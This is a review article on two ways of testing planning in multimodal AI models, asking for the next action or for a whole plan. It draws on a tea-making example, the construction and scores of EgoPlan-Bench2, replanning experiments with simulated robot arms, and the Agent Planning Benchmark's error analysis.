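# Next-Action Prediction and Full Action-Sequence Generation in Evaluating the Planning of Multimodal Models

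## What the two kinds of question ask of a model

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Researchers can test how well such a model plans with two kinds of question. In a next-action question, they show the model a goal, the progress so far and the current view, and ask for one action. In a whole-plan question, they show it the goal and the starting situation, and ask for every action in order.

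A whole-plan question differs from a series of next-action questions both in the information the model is given and in what it must work out for itself.

### The planning problem and the tea task

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of a planning problem as a set of states (all the ways the world could be arranged), a set of actions, a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state, a starting state, and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state.

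Take making a cup of tea, with five actions:

- A: fill the kettle
- B: switch it on
- C: put a teabag in the cup
- D: pour the water
- E: remove the teabag

Only part of the order matters. A must precede B, because nobody should switch on an empty kettle. B and C must both precede D, and D must precede E. C doesn't depend on A or B, so the teabag can go into the cup before the kettle is filled, after it is switched on, or in between. That leaves three orders that work: ABCDE, ACBDE and CABDE. A dependency graph shows which steps must come before others and leaves the rest of the order free. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-made graphs of this sort for robot tasks. For the tea task, suppose the testers filmed one person, who worked in the order ABCDE.

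The state of the tea task includes whether the kettle holds water, whether the water is hot, where the teabag is and what is in the cup. A camera doesn't show all of this. An observation is whatever the model receives about the state, such as a photograph, a video clip or a screenshot. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test such models, distinguishes full observation, where the observation is the same as the state, from partial observation, where the model gets an incomplete or noisy view.

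A steel kettle looks the same full or empty, so a model cannot tell from the present frame alone whether anyone has filled it, but it can if it has also seen the last minute of video. This is why, under partial observation, Li and colleagues make the choice of action depend on the history of what the agent has observed and done. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which the agent sees only what is in its field of view and has to remember what it has passed.

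### The next-action question

Write g for the goal, aₜ for the action at step t, and oₜ for the observation just before it. A next-action question is then a function from a goal and a history to a single action:

(g, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) → aₜ

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly this notation for household tasks in a simulator. Strictly speaking, its model gives each possible next action a probability.

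If the question comes after A and B, then t = 3. The model receives the goal "make tea", a record of someone filling the kettle and switching it on, and a current view in which the kettle's light is on, the cup is empty and a box of teabags stands beside it. The answer is C, because A and B have already happened and D comes after the teabag goes in.

In tests built on household video, the model usually receives the past actions as footage rather than as a written list, so it must first recognise which actions it saw and in what order. *EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a clip that runs from the start of the task to a final frame, which stands for the current view, and asks "what action should I take next in order to" reach the goal. *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) stops the clip half a second before the next recorded action, since a hand already reaching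 for the tap would reveal the answer. It also distinguishes planning from comprehension, because earlier question sets on first-person video showed a whole activity and asked what happened in it, whereas a planning question asks about an action that the video has not reached.

The footage shows the results of filling the kettle and switching it on, so the model doesn't have to infer them. However, the model never sees the effect of its own answer.

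The history in a next-action question is a record of earlier actions and observations from a person or a reference run. In the tea example, the person in the film, not the model, performed A and B. The film yields five next-action questions, one for each action, and the history for each is fixed before the model answers any of them. Suppose the model answers C after A, which the ordering rules allow. The next question still shows the kettle on and the cup without a teabag, because the person did B. The question would be the same if the model had answered E, which makes no sense at that point.

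Li and colleagues class tests of this type as offline, meaning that the tester compares one predicted action with the action that a person or a strong model took, and the model never interacts with the environment. Their examples include Mind2Web, which uses saved snapshots of websites, and AndroidControl, which uses recorded steps in phone apps. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) points out that such tests assume the model has stayed on the reference path up to the current step. They also assume that a history the model did not produce can replace its own, even though that history may lack information the model would have had, such as its earlier reasoning.

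### The whole-plan question

A whole-plan question takes away everything after the first observation and asks for all n actions:

(g, o₁) → (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, define their task this way, with one image and one instruction as the input. For tea, the model gets a photograph of a worktop with a cold kettle, an empty cup and a box of teabags, and must answer ABCDE or one of the other two orders. It is never shown the kettle on or the teabag in the cup. When it writes D, it must account for how its own steps B and C would already have changed the scene. The model must therefore supply the transition function itself, whereas in the next-action question the footage showed the effects of earlier actions.

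RoboBench tests models on both kinds of question using robot video. Its whole-plan questions include 1.1 frames on average, compared with 10.9 for its next-action questions. The whole plans average 6.75 steps, and the longest has 55.

Control engineers call a system open loop if it settles all its actions in advance, and closed loop if it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. A question that asks for a whole plan is open loop. If the photograph doesn't show that the box of teabags is empty, the model cannot adapt its plan, because it gives its last action before anyone opens the box. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an open-loop planner where the first picture shows everything that matters, and a closed-loop planner where it doesn't.

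Random outcomes cause a similar problem even when the model can see everything. Aghzal and colleagues mention text games in which the command to go down works only 75% of the time. A fixed list of actions can't include an instruction to try again only if the first attempt fails.

Next-action questions only partly reproduce closed-loop planning. The model has the information that a closed-loop agent would have at that moment, but its answer has no effect on what happens next.

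### The execution test

In a closed-loop execution test, a real or simulated environment carries out the model's action and returns the next observation. The model then chooses another action, and the process repeats until it finishes or runs out of attempts. At each step the model maps a goal and a history to one action, as in the next-action question, but here the model itself chose the earlier actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁, and the observations o₂ to oₜ are their results.

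If a model pours the water straight after B in the tea task, its next image will show a cup of hot water with no teabag, and it will have to choose how to respond. The film contains no such image, so next-action questions drawn from it could not test that choice.

Li and colleagues describe execution tests that include WebArena, a set of working websites, and EmbodiedBench, a set of simulated physical environments. For graphical interfaces, *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) distinguishes single-step prediction on recorded expert runs, which it finds more common, from completing whole tasks in live environments such as OSWorld on the desktop and AndroidWorld on the phone. *UI-S1* (2025) makes the same distinction for training. Recorded data condition each step on what an expert did, while in real use a model has to build on its own earlier outputs.

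Some whole-plan tests run the model's answer in an environment to score it. Xiao and colleagues, for example, apply a plan's actions one by one and check whether the goal is ever met. The question is still open loop, because the model finishes its answer before the run and receives no feedback from it.

*RoboVQA* (Sermanet, Ding and colleagues, 2023), an early robot benchmark, tested step-by-step planning in three settings: 100 long tasks in recorded video, 10 tasks with a live robot steered by a person, and one easy task in which a learned controller moved the robot. A human operator approved or corrected the model's proposed steps so that every task was completed. The live robot provided real observations, but the corrections meant that the model did not have to deal with the consequences of its own bad plans, which is a large part of what an unassisted execution test measures.

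A semi-online test keeps the recorded tasks but puts the model's own earlier outputs into its history where possible. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* uses a version in which the model's own reasoning goes into the history for the next step if its action exactly matches the recorded one. Otherwise, the recorded step goes in. A model that keeps matching therefore reads a history much like the one it would have in real use, but the test never shows a model the screens that its mistakes would have led to.

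### Horizons between one action and the whole plan

The horizon of a question is the number of future actions the model must give in one answer. A next-action question has a horizon of 1, and a question that asks for the whole plan of the tea task has a horizon of 5. Researchers also use "long-horizon" to describe tasks with many steps or distant consequences. A question about a long-horizon task can still have a horizon of 1, such as one that asks only for the fortieth step of an engine repair.

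Some tests fall between the two kinds of question. In Visual Planning for Assistance, a 2023 benchmark used in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), the model is given a goal and the video so far and must predict the next three or four steps. If it had to predict three steps after A and B, the answer would be C, D and E. The model would see the results of A and B but have to imagine those of C and D. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the next one, two or three actions in a partly finished task that involves software tools.

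An agent that writes long plans can still work in a closed loop if it looks again before writing each new plan. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, therefore distinguish the planning horizon, which is the number of actions in each plan, from the control horizon, which is the number the robot carries out before the planner writes a new plan. A tea-making robot could plan actions ABCDE, carry out A and B, look again, and then plan CDE. Its planning horizon is 5 at first, and its control horizon is 2. Wang and colleagues found that most of the robot planners they reviewed replan either after every action or only when something fails, and that earlier work seldom justified the choice.

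### Where the explicit choice comes from

Both kinds of test predate recent multimodal models, but the choice between them became explicit in work on household video. Chen and colleagues built EgoPlan-Bench in 2023 from first-person kitchen recordings and asked only for the next action. A year later, Qiu and colleagues extended the approach to 24 settings, from laundry to blacksmithing. They wrote that a planning test can ask for either a sequence of actions or the next one. They chose the next one because, they argued, people adjust as they go and single actions are the basis for sequences.

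Later benchmarks have tended to include both kinds of question. Luo and colleagues tested 18 models on robot video with next-action questions, whole-plan questions, and questions about whether a subtask was complete. Sun, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test of 12 models on tool use, and every model scored lower when it had to write the whole plan.

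## The case for asking for the next action

Qiu and colleagues gave two reasons for building EgoPlan-Bench2 from next-action questions. First, people in the middle of a long task keep adjusting to what they see, and a model that has to give every action at the start cannot do that, so a whole-plan question simulates human decision-making badly. Second, errors accumulate over a sequence, so a model should master single actions before it is tested on whole sequences.

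Either argument could be right without the other. The argument from feedback applies even to a model that never makes a mistake, because some facts can be learned only once a task is under way. The argument from single actions is only about mistakes. It also suggests that a model good at whole plans should already be good at next actions, and recent robot tests give some evidence on whether that is true.

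### How EgoPlan-Bench2 turns video into questions

Qiu and colleagues started with Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday life. The version they used had 9,611 videos, about 3,900 hours, with short timestamped notes on what the camera wearer was doing. They threw out uncertain notes, notes of fewer than three words and notes about other people, then used GPT-4 to rewrite the rest as phrases such as "close washing machine".

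Each note has a single timestamp, but the clip in a question must stop before the next action starts, so the researchers estimated start times from the average gap between notes in each video. If that gap is β seconds, they treat an action with timestamp t as running from t − β/(2α) to t + β/(2α), where α is 4.9 for the whole collection. In a video with a note every five seconds, this method gives every action a length of about one second, even though sawing a plank takes longer than flipping a switch.

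The researchers then gave GPT-4 the notes for a stretch of video and a summary, and it generated an overall goal with sub-goals. For example, it split "Remove clothes from washing machine and store them" into taking the clothes out, folding them and putting them in a drawer. This step removed aimless activity such as chatting or strolling. They kept goals and sub-goals that took between 4 and 20 actions, as Chen and colleagues had done for the first EgoPlan-Bench, so that tasks from short and long videos would be roughly similar in difficulty.

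Each action in a task could be the right answer to one question, with three other actions from the same task as the wrong answers. If the right answer in the tea task is C (put a teabag in the cup), the wrong ones might be A (fill the kettle), B (switch it on) and D (pour the water). All four are part of making tea, so a model can't rule any of them out from the goal alone. GPT-4 also grouped a task's actions by meaning, and each wrong option came from a different group to keep near-synonyms out of the same question.

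The last frame needed the most care because it had to fall between the previous action and the next one, show the objects involved, and not reveal the answer. The researchers took five candidate frames at quarter-second intervals, starting from half a second before the next action. They had InternVL-1.5, an open multimodal model, predict the next action from each frame alone, and discarded the frames where it succeeded. They also used InternVL-1.5 to check that the relevant objects were visible, since "pick up the scissors" would not be a reasonable choice if the frame showed no scissors.

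In the last two checks, the researchers first removed any question that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone. They repeated each question with the options in a different order so that a lucky guess would rarely count. Human annotators then watched each clip and answered the question. They removed blurry or unclear items and kept a question only if their answer matched the recorded one. This left 1,321 questions from 1,113 videos, with clips that run from a few seconds to five minutes.

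The prompt tells the model to reply only with the letter of the best option.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The original results, from 2024, are now out of date. Qiu and colleagues tested 21 models, and most scored between 23% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4V did best, with 32.63% overall. It scored 36.67% on daily life but only 27.72% on work such as carpentry and laboratory tasks.

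Much of the difficulty seems to have been in reading the video. GPT-4V received eight frames from each clip, regardless of the clip's length. In one example, the camera wearer briefly pressed a machine's switch between two sampled frames, and GPT-4V chose an action that was already finished. The researchers tried different prompts and found that the most useful information about the past was a short, accurate, ordered list of the actions so far. Combining such prompts with boxes drawn around objects in the last frame and repeated attempts improved GPT-4V's performance by 10.24% without any training.

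Later models score much higher. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) reports scores for several 2025 models in one shared set-up, and the best reached about 43%. The highest score for 2026 is 69.3%, which *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra. That run used the model's low thinking setting, so the model may be able to score higher.

| Model | Source of the score | EgoPlan-Bench2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
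| GPT-4V | Qiu and colleagues | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Embodied-R1.5* | 42.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied | *Embodied-R1.5* | 43.0% |
| MiMo-Embodied | *PhysBrain 1.5* | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | *Embodied-R1.5* | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | *PhysBrain 1.5* | 48.4% |
| Embodied-R1.5 | *Embodied-R1.5* | 53.8% |
| PhysBrain 1.5 | *PhysBrain 1.5* | 62.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | *PhysBrain 1.5* | 69.3% |

MiMo-Embodied appears twice, with scores five points apart. The number of frames, the prompt and the thinking setting can all affect a score, so a gap of a few points between models from different papers means little. The rise from 33% to 69% is too large to be explained by these differences in setup.

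Scores on the first EgoPlan-Bench have also risen. Chen and colleagues tested 28 models in their original study, and GPT-4V scored highest, at 37.98%. In November 2026, *ACE-Brain-0.7* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported 75.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 74.5% for its own model, also called ACE-Brain-0.7, and 70.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the increase could be due to a change in scoring. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to the wording of each option, whereas the later scores use the option the model names in its reply.

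### Why two obvious yardsticks don't work

The filters in EgoPlan-Bench2 distort comparisons of these scores with what an ordinary 2024 model or a person could do.

InternVL-1.5 is the clearest case of a model put at a disadvantage by the filtering. The researchers discarded frames from which it had guessed the action, so the finished test has fewer of the images it could read. It scored 25.59% on this test and would probably have scored higher on an unfiltered one, though by an unknown amount. GPT-4V may also have been at a disadvantage, though a smaller one, because the researchers used GPT-4, a closely related model, to remove questions that were answerable from text.

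Human accuracy has the opposite bias. Suppose annotators answer 1,000 draft questions and get 800 right. If the researchers keep only those 800, the annotators' accuracy rises from 80% on the draft to 100% on the finished test. A new group of people would make some mistakes, but they would still face a test without the questions that confused the first group. Chen and colleagues were stricter in the first EgoPlan-Bench, keeping a question only if two annotators, working independently, both chose the recorded answer.

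The human check is still useful, because a question that careful viewers get wrong may well be a bad question. But a high human score on the final set reflects the filtering more than how hard it is for people to predict another person's next step in a kitchen.

### What feedback is worth

A variant of the tea task shows how much the argument from feedback can support. In it, the tea is in a closed tin that holds either teabags or loose tea, with equal probability. A teabag goes straight into the cup, but loose tea has to go into an infuser first.

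A fixed list of actions can include opening the tin, but the actions after that can suit only one of the two kinds of tea, so the list works half the time. A model that chooses one action at a time opens the tin, looks inside and picks the next action to suit the tea. It always succeeds if it makes no other mistakes.

The size of this advantage depends on how uncertain the contents are. If the tin holds teabags with probability p, the best fixed list succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p), and looking adds the remainder:

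value of looking = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

At even odds, that is 50 percentage points. It falls to 5 points if 95% of tins hold teabags, and to zero if the label shows what is inside.

Before touching anything, a model could also write: "Open the tin. If it holds teabags, put one in the cup. Otherwise, fill the infuser and put that in the cup." This is a complete plan, and it also succeeds every time. Researchers in automated planning call it a conditional or contingent plan. The tin example therefore shows a problem with fixed sequences but gives no reason to avoid planning ahead. Qiu and colleagues' objection to making a model "generate all action sequences at once" is fair for whole-plan questions that accept only a flat list, but it does not apply to whole-plan questions that allow an "if".

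Conditional plans can get long, though. Three unknowns of this kind need only three "ifs" if each one affects just its own few steps. But if later actions depend on the combination, the plan may have to cover 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, and with ten unknowns it could be 1,024. A model that chooses each action as it goes has to deal only with the case it meets. It can also respond to things, such as a tin full of buttons, that nobody would have thought to put in the plan.

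Next-action questions from recorded video partly test this. If the clip ends after the person has opened the tin, a good model should use what it can see inside. But the video shows only one possible set of contents. If the tin held teabags, no question from that video can test whether the model would have chosen the infuser for loose tea. A direct test would need two videos that are alike until the tin opens but show different contents. Both would have the same four answer options, and the model would get credit only if it answered both correctly.

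### Whether models use what they see

The argument from feedback depends on models using visual input to answer next-action questions. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao et al., 2026) questions whether existing benchmarks require much of this, arguing that they reward plausible text, so a model can do well by knowing how tasks usually go.

*ACE-Brain-0.7* reports controls that changed only the images in the first EgoPlan-Bench. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and a version they had trained on 3.7 million questions, most of them about the course of a task. Without images, both models fell to within three points of chance. Lu and colleagues' worry therefore looks wrong for this benchmark, because these models gain almost nothing from the text alone.

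Qwen3.5-9B scored 48.8%, and lost only 1.2 points when shown just the last frame. It apparently chose actions that suited the current view and ignored the earlier steps. The trained model lost 12.1 points, so it did use the earlier frames. But it still scored more than 30 points above chance with the last frame alone, so a single image of a kitchen worktop evidently narrows the options a good deal.

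EgoPlan-Bench2's check on the last frame was meant to deal with this problem. The first EgoPlan-Bench had no such check and relied on cutting the clip half a second early. But the check depends on InternVL-1.5, and a frame that model couldn't interpret in 2024 might be easy for a 2026 model. Running the last-frame control on EgoPlan-Bench2 with current models would show how much of the history they need.

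The same researchers also built something close to the two-film test, using 114 pairs of questions from EgoPlan-Bench recordings. Both questions in a pair have the same goal and four options but come from different moments in the recording, so the right answer changes. A model that ignores the images can't get both right.

Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 47.4% of the questions from one moment and 42.1% of those from the other. It got both right in 15.8% of pairs, below the figure of about 20% expected if its successes were independent (0.474 × 0.421), which suggests that it often gave the same answer at both moments. The trained version scored 68.4% and 71.1% on the single questions and got both right in 54.4% of pairs, a little above the 49% expected under independence.

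These pairs measure what Qiu and colleagues care about, whether a model adjusts to events, better than plain accuracy does. The paired score shows that a model can score 45% on single questions while hardly adjusting at all.

The strongest models, by contrast, predict where a task is going but overestimate how much of it is done. When GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and ACE-Brain-0.7 chose wrongly on the kitchen videos, they picked one of the three steps just after the correct one 11 to 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In the tea task, a model making this mistake would choose to pour the water before the teabag is in the cup.

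### Experiments that compare replanning with a single plan

If feedback matters that much, a robot that can revise its plan should beat one that can't. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to put objects in a basket or on a plate while following rules about the order. They used three models and four sets of tasks, for a total of 12 scenarios, each with 50 random starting positions. Nothing moved unless the robot moved it, and the prompt gave the model every object's location, so a perfect planner would have gained nothing from looking again.

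In one condition, the model wrote a single plan and the robot carried it out until it finished or failed. In the other, the robot started with the same plan, but the model could write one new plan if an action failed. Replanning got all the objects into place more often in all 12 scenarios, by 21.7 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Full task completion also requires obeying the rules about order. Replanning raised the full completion rate in 11 scenarios, and both conditions scored zero in the twelfth. The average gain in full completion was about 15 points.

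The single plan did better on one of Wang and colleagues' measures, how often the final plan obeyed all the ordering rules, whether or not the objects ended up in place. It led in three scenarios, replanning led in one, and the rest were ties, but none of the differences was significant. All three of the single plan's wins came from the hardest task, a fruit salad for someone who dislikes sour fruit. With Llama-4-Maverick, for example, 44% of single plans obeyed the rules, against 34% after replanning.

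This makes sense because collisions triggered new plans, and a collision shows the model that it put something in the wrong place. If the model puts the soup can in before the lemon when the rules require the lemon first, nothing happens, so it gets no signal that the order was wrong. On a task that involved sorting fruit from other objects, replanning raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of correct placement from 69% to 96%. Its rate of full completion rose only from 8.3% to 8.9%, because about nine in ten of its plans broke a rule about order.

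More frequent feedback didn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues compared replanning every two actions with replanning at intervals of half the task's length or its full length. The shortest interval gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but the advantage was significant in only two. On the task of packing coloured cubes, Llama-4-Maverick completed 71.4% of trials with a single plan but only 30.6% when it replanned every two actions. Its plans obeyed the order rules slightly more often when it replanned, so the drop came from how it placed the cubes. Each new plan gave it another chance to move a well-placed cube to a bad spot.

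The models also relied on their previous plan and the record of which actions had succeeded. When Wang and colleagues withheld both, performance fell in 21 of 24 comparisons, even though the models could still see the current scene. The average difference was 28.2 percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick's score on the coloured cubes, already down to 30.6%, dropped to zero.

All the planners in this study wrote complete plans every time. The results therefore support revising plans in response to events, which isn't quite the same as choosing one action at a time. They support the argument from feedback more than the use of next-action questions as a format.

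*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu et al., 2026) found a much bigger effect. GPT-5.5 controlled a simulated arm by writing short Python programs. In the replanning condition, the model looked at new camera images every 50 time steps and rewrote its program, about ten times per attempt. In the other condition, it wrote one program at the start, which ran for all 500 steps. Across 57 household tasks, with one attempt at each, replanning succeeded on 20 (35.1%) and the single program on 2 (3.5%).

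Logs from a larger set of 75 pick-and-place attempts record at least one failed grasp in 55. In 15 of those 55 (27.3%), the model later went back and lifted the object. Replanning lets the model look again after a failed grasp, which the single program doesn't allow, but most of these attempts still didn't recover.

The single program in this experiment could also handle conditional plans. Python allows conditions, and the program received updated positions of the arm and the objects at every step, so it could have included "if the object is still on the table, try again lower down". It still almost always failed. Anticipating every way a grasp can go wrong is apparently much harder for the model than correcting a failure that has just happened.

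The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the worked examples in the prompt each cover only one phase of a task. Such examples suit a model that will get another turn in 50 steps better than one that must write everything at once. The sample is also small. Naouali and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any of their three groups of tasks, but intervals calculated from their results do overlap in two. For the 10 simple picks, the intervals are 31% to 83% with replanning and 2% to 40% without. For the 17 living-room tasks, they are 10% to 47% with replanning and 0% to 18% without. The overall result is much firmer, since its intervals of 24% to 48% and 1% to 12% don't overlap.

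### How people plan

Qiu and colleagues appeal to how people behave, which researchers studied long before multimodal models existed. Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1979), in *A Cognitive Model of Planning*, asked people to think aloud while they planned a day of errands around a fictional town. The participants moved back and forth between the broad outline and the details, rather than settling the outline first. Someone working out a route might notice that two shops were close together and change the whole order of the day. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning.

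The study fits part of what Qiu and colleagues say, in that people revise as they notice things and don't produce a plan from first action to last in one pass. But these people were revising before they had run any errands, and everything they noticed came from studying a map and thinking about it. The study is evidence that people make multi-step plans in advance, and that a fair whole-plan question should let a model draft and revise before it answers.

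Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Each turn has the form of a next-action question, since a player sees the current position and makes one move before seeing the opponent's reply. The researchers fitted players' choices with a model that searches through possible future moves, and found that stronger players searched deeper.

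People act one step at a time and adjust, but good players choose each step by thinking several steps ahead. This weakens any suggestion that next-action questions are closer to human decisions because people don't plan sequences. Van Opheusden and colleagues could estimate how far ahead people were looking because they had many moves from the same game and a detailed model of how players search. A percentage of correct answers on EgoPlan-Bench2 doesn't show how far ahead a model is looking. A model might choose "put a teabag in the cup" because it has worked out the next three steps or because there is a box of teabags in the picture.

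Neither study involved household work with real objects, where looking takes little effort and most mistakes are easy to undo. People probably plan less in a kitchen than in a board game. Still, the evidence supports the more modest claim that people mix planning ahead with adjusting to events, and that a test that removes either one only partly simulates how people act.

### Whether single actions come first

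The case for asking for the next action rests partly on how errors build up over a sequence. Qiu and colleagues also describe predicting one action as the groundwork for predicting many, but recent results on RoboBench don't fit this claim well.

*ACE-Brain-0.7* uses a version of RoboBench in which models answer in ordinary language and a model judge compares each answer with a reference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 on writing whole plans and 39.0 on naming the next subtask. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5 and 34.7. If single actions were the easier skill that models acquire first, the next-subtask scores should be higher than the whole-plan scores.

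Those levels could mislead, because a point may not be equally hard to earn on a plan and on a single step. In the tool-use test by Sun, Wang and colleagues, every model did worse on whole plans. The ranking of models is more informative because it compares scores only on the same kind of question. ACE-Brain-0.7 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 10.1 points on whole plans but led it by 13.1 points on the next subtask. One of the two closed models also wrote the best plans in all seven families of robot tasks that the researchers compared, while ACE-Brain-0.7 was best at the next subtask in six.

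Without images, the version of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers had trained on task questions lost 1.5 points on whole plans and 13.0 points on the next subtask. General knowledge of how tasks go is therefore enough to write many of the plans, but not to tell which step a particular robot has reached.

The researchers then gave models the correct plan as a numbered list and asked which step came next. The original Qwen3.5-9B was right 18.4% of the time, below the 33.4% it would have scored by always naming the most common step number. The trained version reached 51.8%. Because the plan was provided, the original model only had to work out how far through it the robot was, and it failed to do so.

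Next-action questions test whether a model can keep track of a task in progress. A model must do this in order to act, and a well-written plan doesn't show that it can. This is a better reason to use these questions than the idea that they are a first step towards whole plans.

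## The case for asking for the whole plan

A model that can choose the next action in a task already under way may still be unable to plan the whole task in advance. A next-action question includes a record of earlier actions, so part of the plan is already given. When asked for the whole plan, the model must work out what the task involves, which steps depend on others and when the list is complete.

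### What one sensible action can hide

Suppose that, in the tea task, the tap is in another room and the only way to get water to the kettle is to carry it in the cup. Putting a teabag in the cup first looks reasonable, because the cup will eventually need one, but then the cup can't carry clean water. A model that chose this action would fail a next-action question. However, a model could pass that question just because people usually fill the kettle first. The full list is better evidence of planning, because the model has to fetch the water and empty the cup into the kettle before adding the teabag.

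The full list also shows whether the model has included every action. A next-action question asked after A, B, C and D gives the model four of the five actions and implies that something remains. A model that writes the whole list gets neither kind of help. If it omits the last action, taking the teabag out, its list ends at D.

A single action also can't show the total cost of a plan. Sun, Wang and colleagues priced every software tool in 106 planning tasks, then added tools that did the work of two or three others for less, along with decoys that were overpriced or didn't quite fit the task. Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct plans for 91.2% of the tasks at an average cost of 12.5 units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 82.5% at 15.4 units. Whether a tool is good value depends on which later steps it makes unnecessary, so it can't be judged by the price of one call.

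Asking for the whole plan is also practical when the first picture shows everything that matters and actions have predictable results, because the planner gains nothing by waiting for more observations. Someone who must approve a laboratory procedure or a change to a company's records needs to see every step beforehand, since a later step may be irreversible even if the first is harmless. Generating one answer also usually takes less computation than generating many.

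### How the Agent Planning Benchmark works

The Agent Planning Benchmark, which Sun, Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, is the fullest comparison of the two formats. It has 4,209 cases in which a model must plan the use of software tools, some of them involving images or video. The two main parts are 1,109 whole-plan cases and 900 step-wise cases.

In a whole-plan case, the model receives a request and a list of tools. It writes a short strategy, then a chain of tool calls, with the inputs and reason for each. It can't run anything, so when an input depends on an earlier result, the model describes where the value will come from.

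In a step-wise case, the model also receives the actions so far and what the tools returned, and it outputs only the next one to three actions.

The tasks come from five existing datasets and from real requests to an online agent service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lengthened the tasks from four of the datasets. One task was originally to work out how much the beer on a table should cost according to the menu. The longer version adds a check for any discount, a 10% service charge, 7% sales tax, a three-way split and an itemised receipt. The model has to put the discount check before the bill calculation in its plan, although the request mentions the discount after the split.

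Reference solutions for the whole-plan cases average 12.5 steps, and 85 of them have more than 20. Two of the researchers independently checked every whole-plan case.

A model judge grades the answers using a reference solution, but it can accept a different solution that works. The correctness rate is the share of answers the judge accepts as sound, executable and complete. The plan grade measures how bad the failures are, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For example, a whole plan with the right general flow but one missing or faulty component gets 0.6, and one with a single simple step right gets 0.2.

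The judge also looks for six types of error, and one answer can contain several. The table shows how often each type occurred, averaged over the 12 models that Sun, Wang and colleagues tested.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Whole plans | Step-wise answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The model misreads what the user wants | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| Incompleteness | A whole plan omits a subtask, or a step-wise answer stops too early | 20.8% | 2.0% |
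| Constraint | The answer breaks an explicit instruction | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| Logic | A step lacks a prerequisite or uses a result that isn't available yet | 26.9% | 27.2% |
| Tool use | The model misunderstands a tool or the input it needs | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| Hallucination | The model invents a tool, a fact or a result | 14.1% | 1.4% |

### What the errors reveal

Omissions, broken constraints and hallucinations are far more common in whole plans than in next-action answers. Some of this is due to length, because a plan of a dozen steps has more chances to break a rule than an answer of one to three. But length doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because a longer answer also has more chances for faulty logic and misused tools, and those errors are about equally common in both formats.

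Differences in grading complicate this comparison. The judge is told to count even a potential error in a step-wise answer as an error, but to focus on whether a whole plan could solve the task. The stricter rule probably raises the step-wise error figures for logic and tool use.

The results support the claims about subtasks and constraints better than the claim about ordering. GPT-5 broke a constraint in 16.4% of its whole plans and 5.9% of its step-wise answers. Logic errors were less common in its whole plans (6.3%) than in its step-wise answers (16.3%). If putting dependent actions in order were the main difficulty of a whole plan, the rate of logic errors in whole plans should be higher.

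Whole-plan questions also separated the models more sharply. Correctness rates on whole plans ranged from 8.4% to GPT-5's 74.5%, compared with 38.8% to 80.1% on step-wise cases. GPT-4o trailed GPT-5 by about 20 points on step-wise cases but by 55 points on whole plans. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the wider spread is useful to anyone choosing between models.

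Unlike the correctness rate, the plan grade measures how close an incorrect plan came to being correct. GPT-5's whole plans received an average grade of 0.91. If its correct plans all received 1, the incorrect ones must have averaged about 0.65, so a typical failure was a mostly sound plan with one component missing or wrong, and a reviewer might need to fix only that component.

### Irrelevant tools

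Real software agents often have many more tools than a task needs. To imitate this, Sun, Wang and colleagues took 150 cases in each format and added 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 tools that looked relevant but couldn't help. For a request to analyse a company's shares, one extra tool fetched the company's logo and another fetched biographies of its executives.

When extra tools were added, GPT-5's correctness rate fell by 22.0 points on whole plans, from 77.3% to 55.4%, but by only 6.7 points on step-wise cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell by 12.3 points on whole plans and 0.9 on step-wise cases. Across all 12 models, the average drop was 6.1 points on whole plans and 0.8 on step-wise cases. Some weaker models barely changed, though several scored low to begin with. InternVL3.5-30B, for example, got only 12.0% of whole plans right before the extra tools were added.

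Sun, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of choices. A whole plan requires the model to pick a tool many times, and one bad pick can spoil the steps that depend on it. The recorded history may also help the model answer step by step, since it shows which tools have worked on the task so far.

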